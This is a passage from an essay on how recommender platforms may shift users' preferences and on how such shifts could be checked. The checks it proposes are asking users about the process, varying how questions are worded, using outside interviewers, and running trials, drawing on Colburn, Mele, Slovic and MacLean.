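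To judge that, the platform could ask whether people endorse the process as well as the result. Franklin and colleagues call people's views about how their preferences form "preference-change preferences". They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves a person unable to understand why she has the preference, whereas learning and deliberately working on one's own character are acceptable. A platform could tell a user that her target has fallen from 60% to 42%, describe the lectures it showed her in the meantime, and ask whether she is happy with how the target changed. She would probably object if she learned that the system had picked dull lectures.

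But a process that changes a user's values can also change her view of the process. In Mele's example, the dean's brainwashers could also have made Beth approve of brainwashing. So when a user first states a goal, the platform should also ask which kinds of change she would welcome. She might say that she would like to develop a taste for harder lectures and would want a warning if she started asking for fewer. This answer shouldn't bind her permanently, since she could learn something that changes it. But if her later answer conflicts with it, the platform has a reason to ask her about the conflict.

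Asking in several ways addresses a different problem, which is that the wording of a question can shape the answer. If she wants more lectures when the app asks about her ideals, but more gossip when it asks her to divide up an hour, she may not have a settled preference, and the platform shouldn't rearrange her feed based on either answer. If she gives the same answer to every version, the wording probably didn't create her preference. The feed still might have created it, because Beth would answer consistently too.

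Someone other than the platform, such as a university or a consumer group, could also ask the questions. It would have no stake in whether the user says 60% or 30%, and it needn't show her the platform's predictions. But it couldn't ask in a perfectly neutral way. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors who present the options and leave the decision to the patient. If patients form their preferences during the conversation, the doctor is helping to form them, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. The same applies to an outside interviewer. The interview would also come only after months of scrolling, so it could remove the influence of the platform's questions but not the influence of its feed.

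A trial can reveal more than an interview, as with the early school-leaver's free course. Suppose the user now says that 30% is enough. The outside organisation could choose good lectures for a few weeks and bring her feed up to the 60% she first asked for. If she then wants to stay at 60%, her lower answer probably reflected what the platform had been showing her. If she still wants 30%, the platform should accept that and stop treating her original request as what she really wants.
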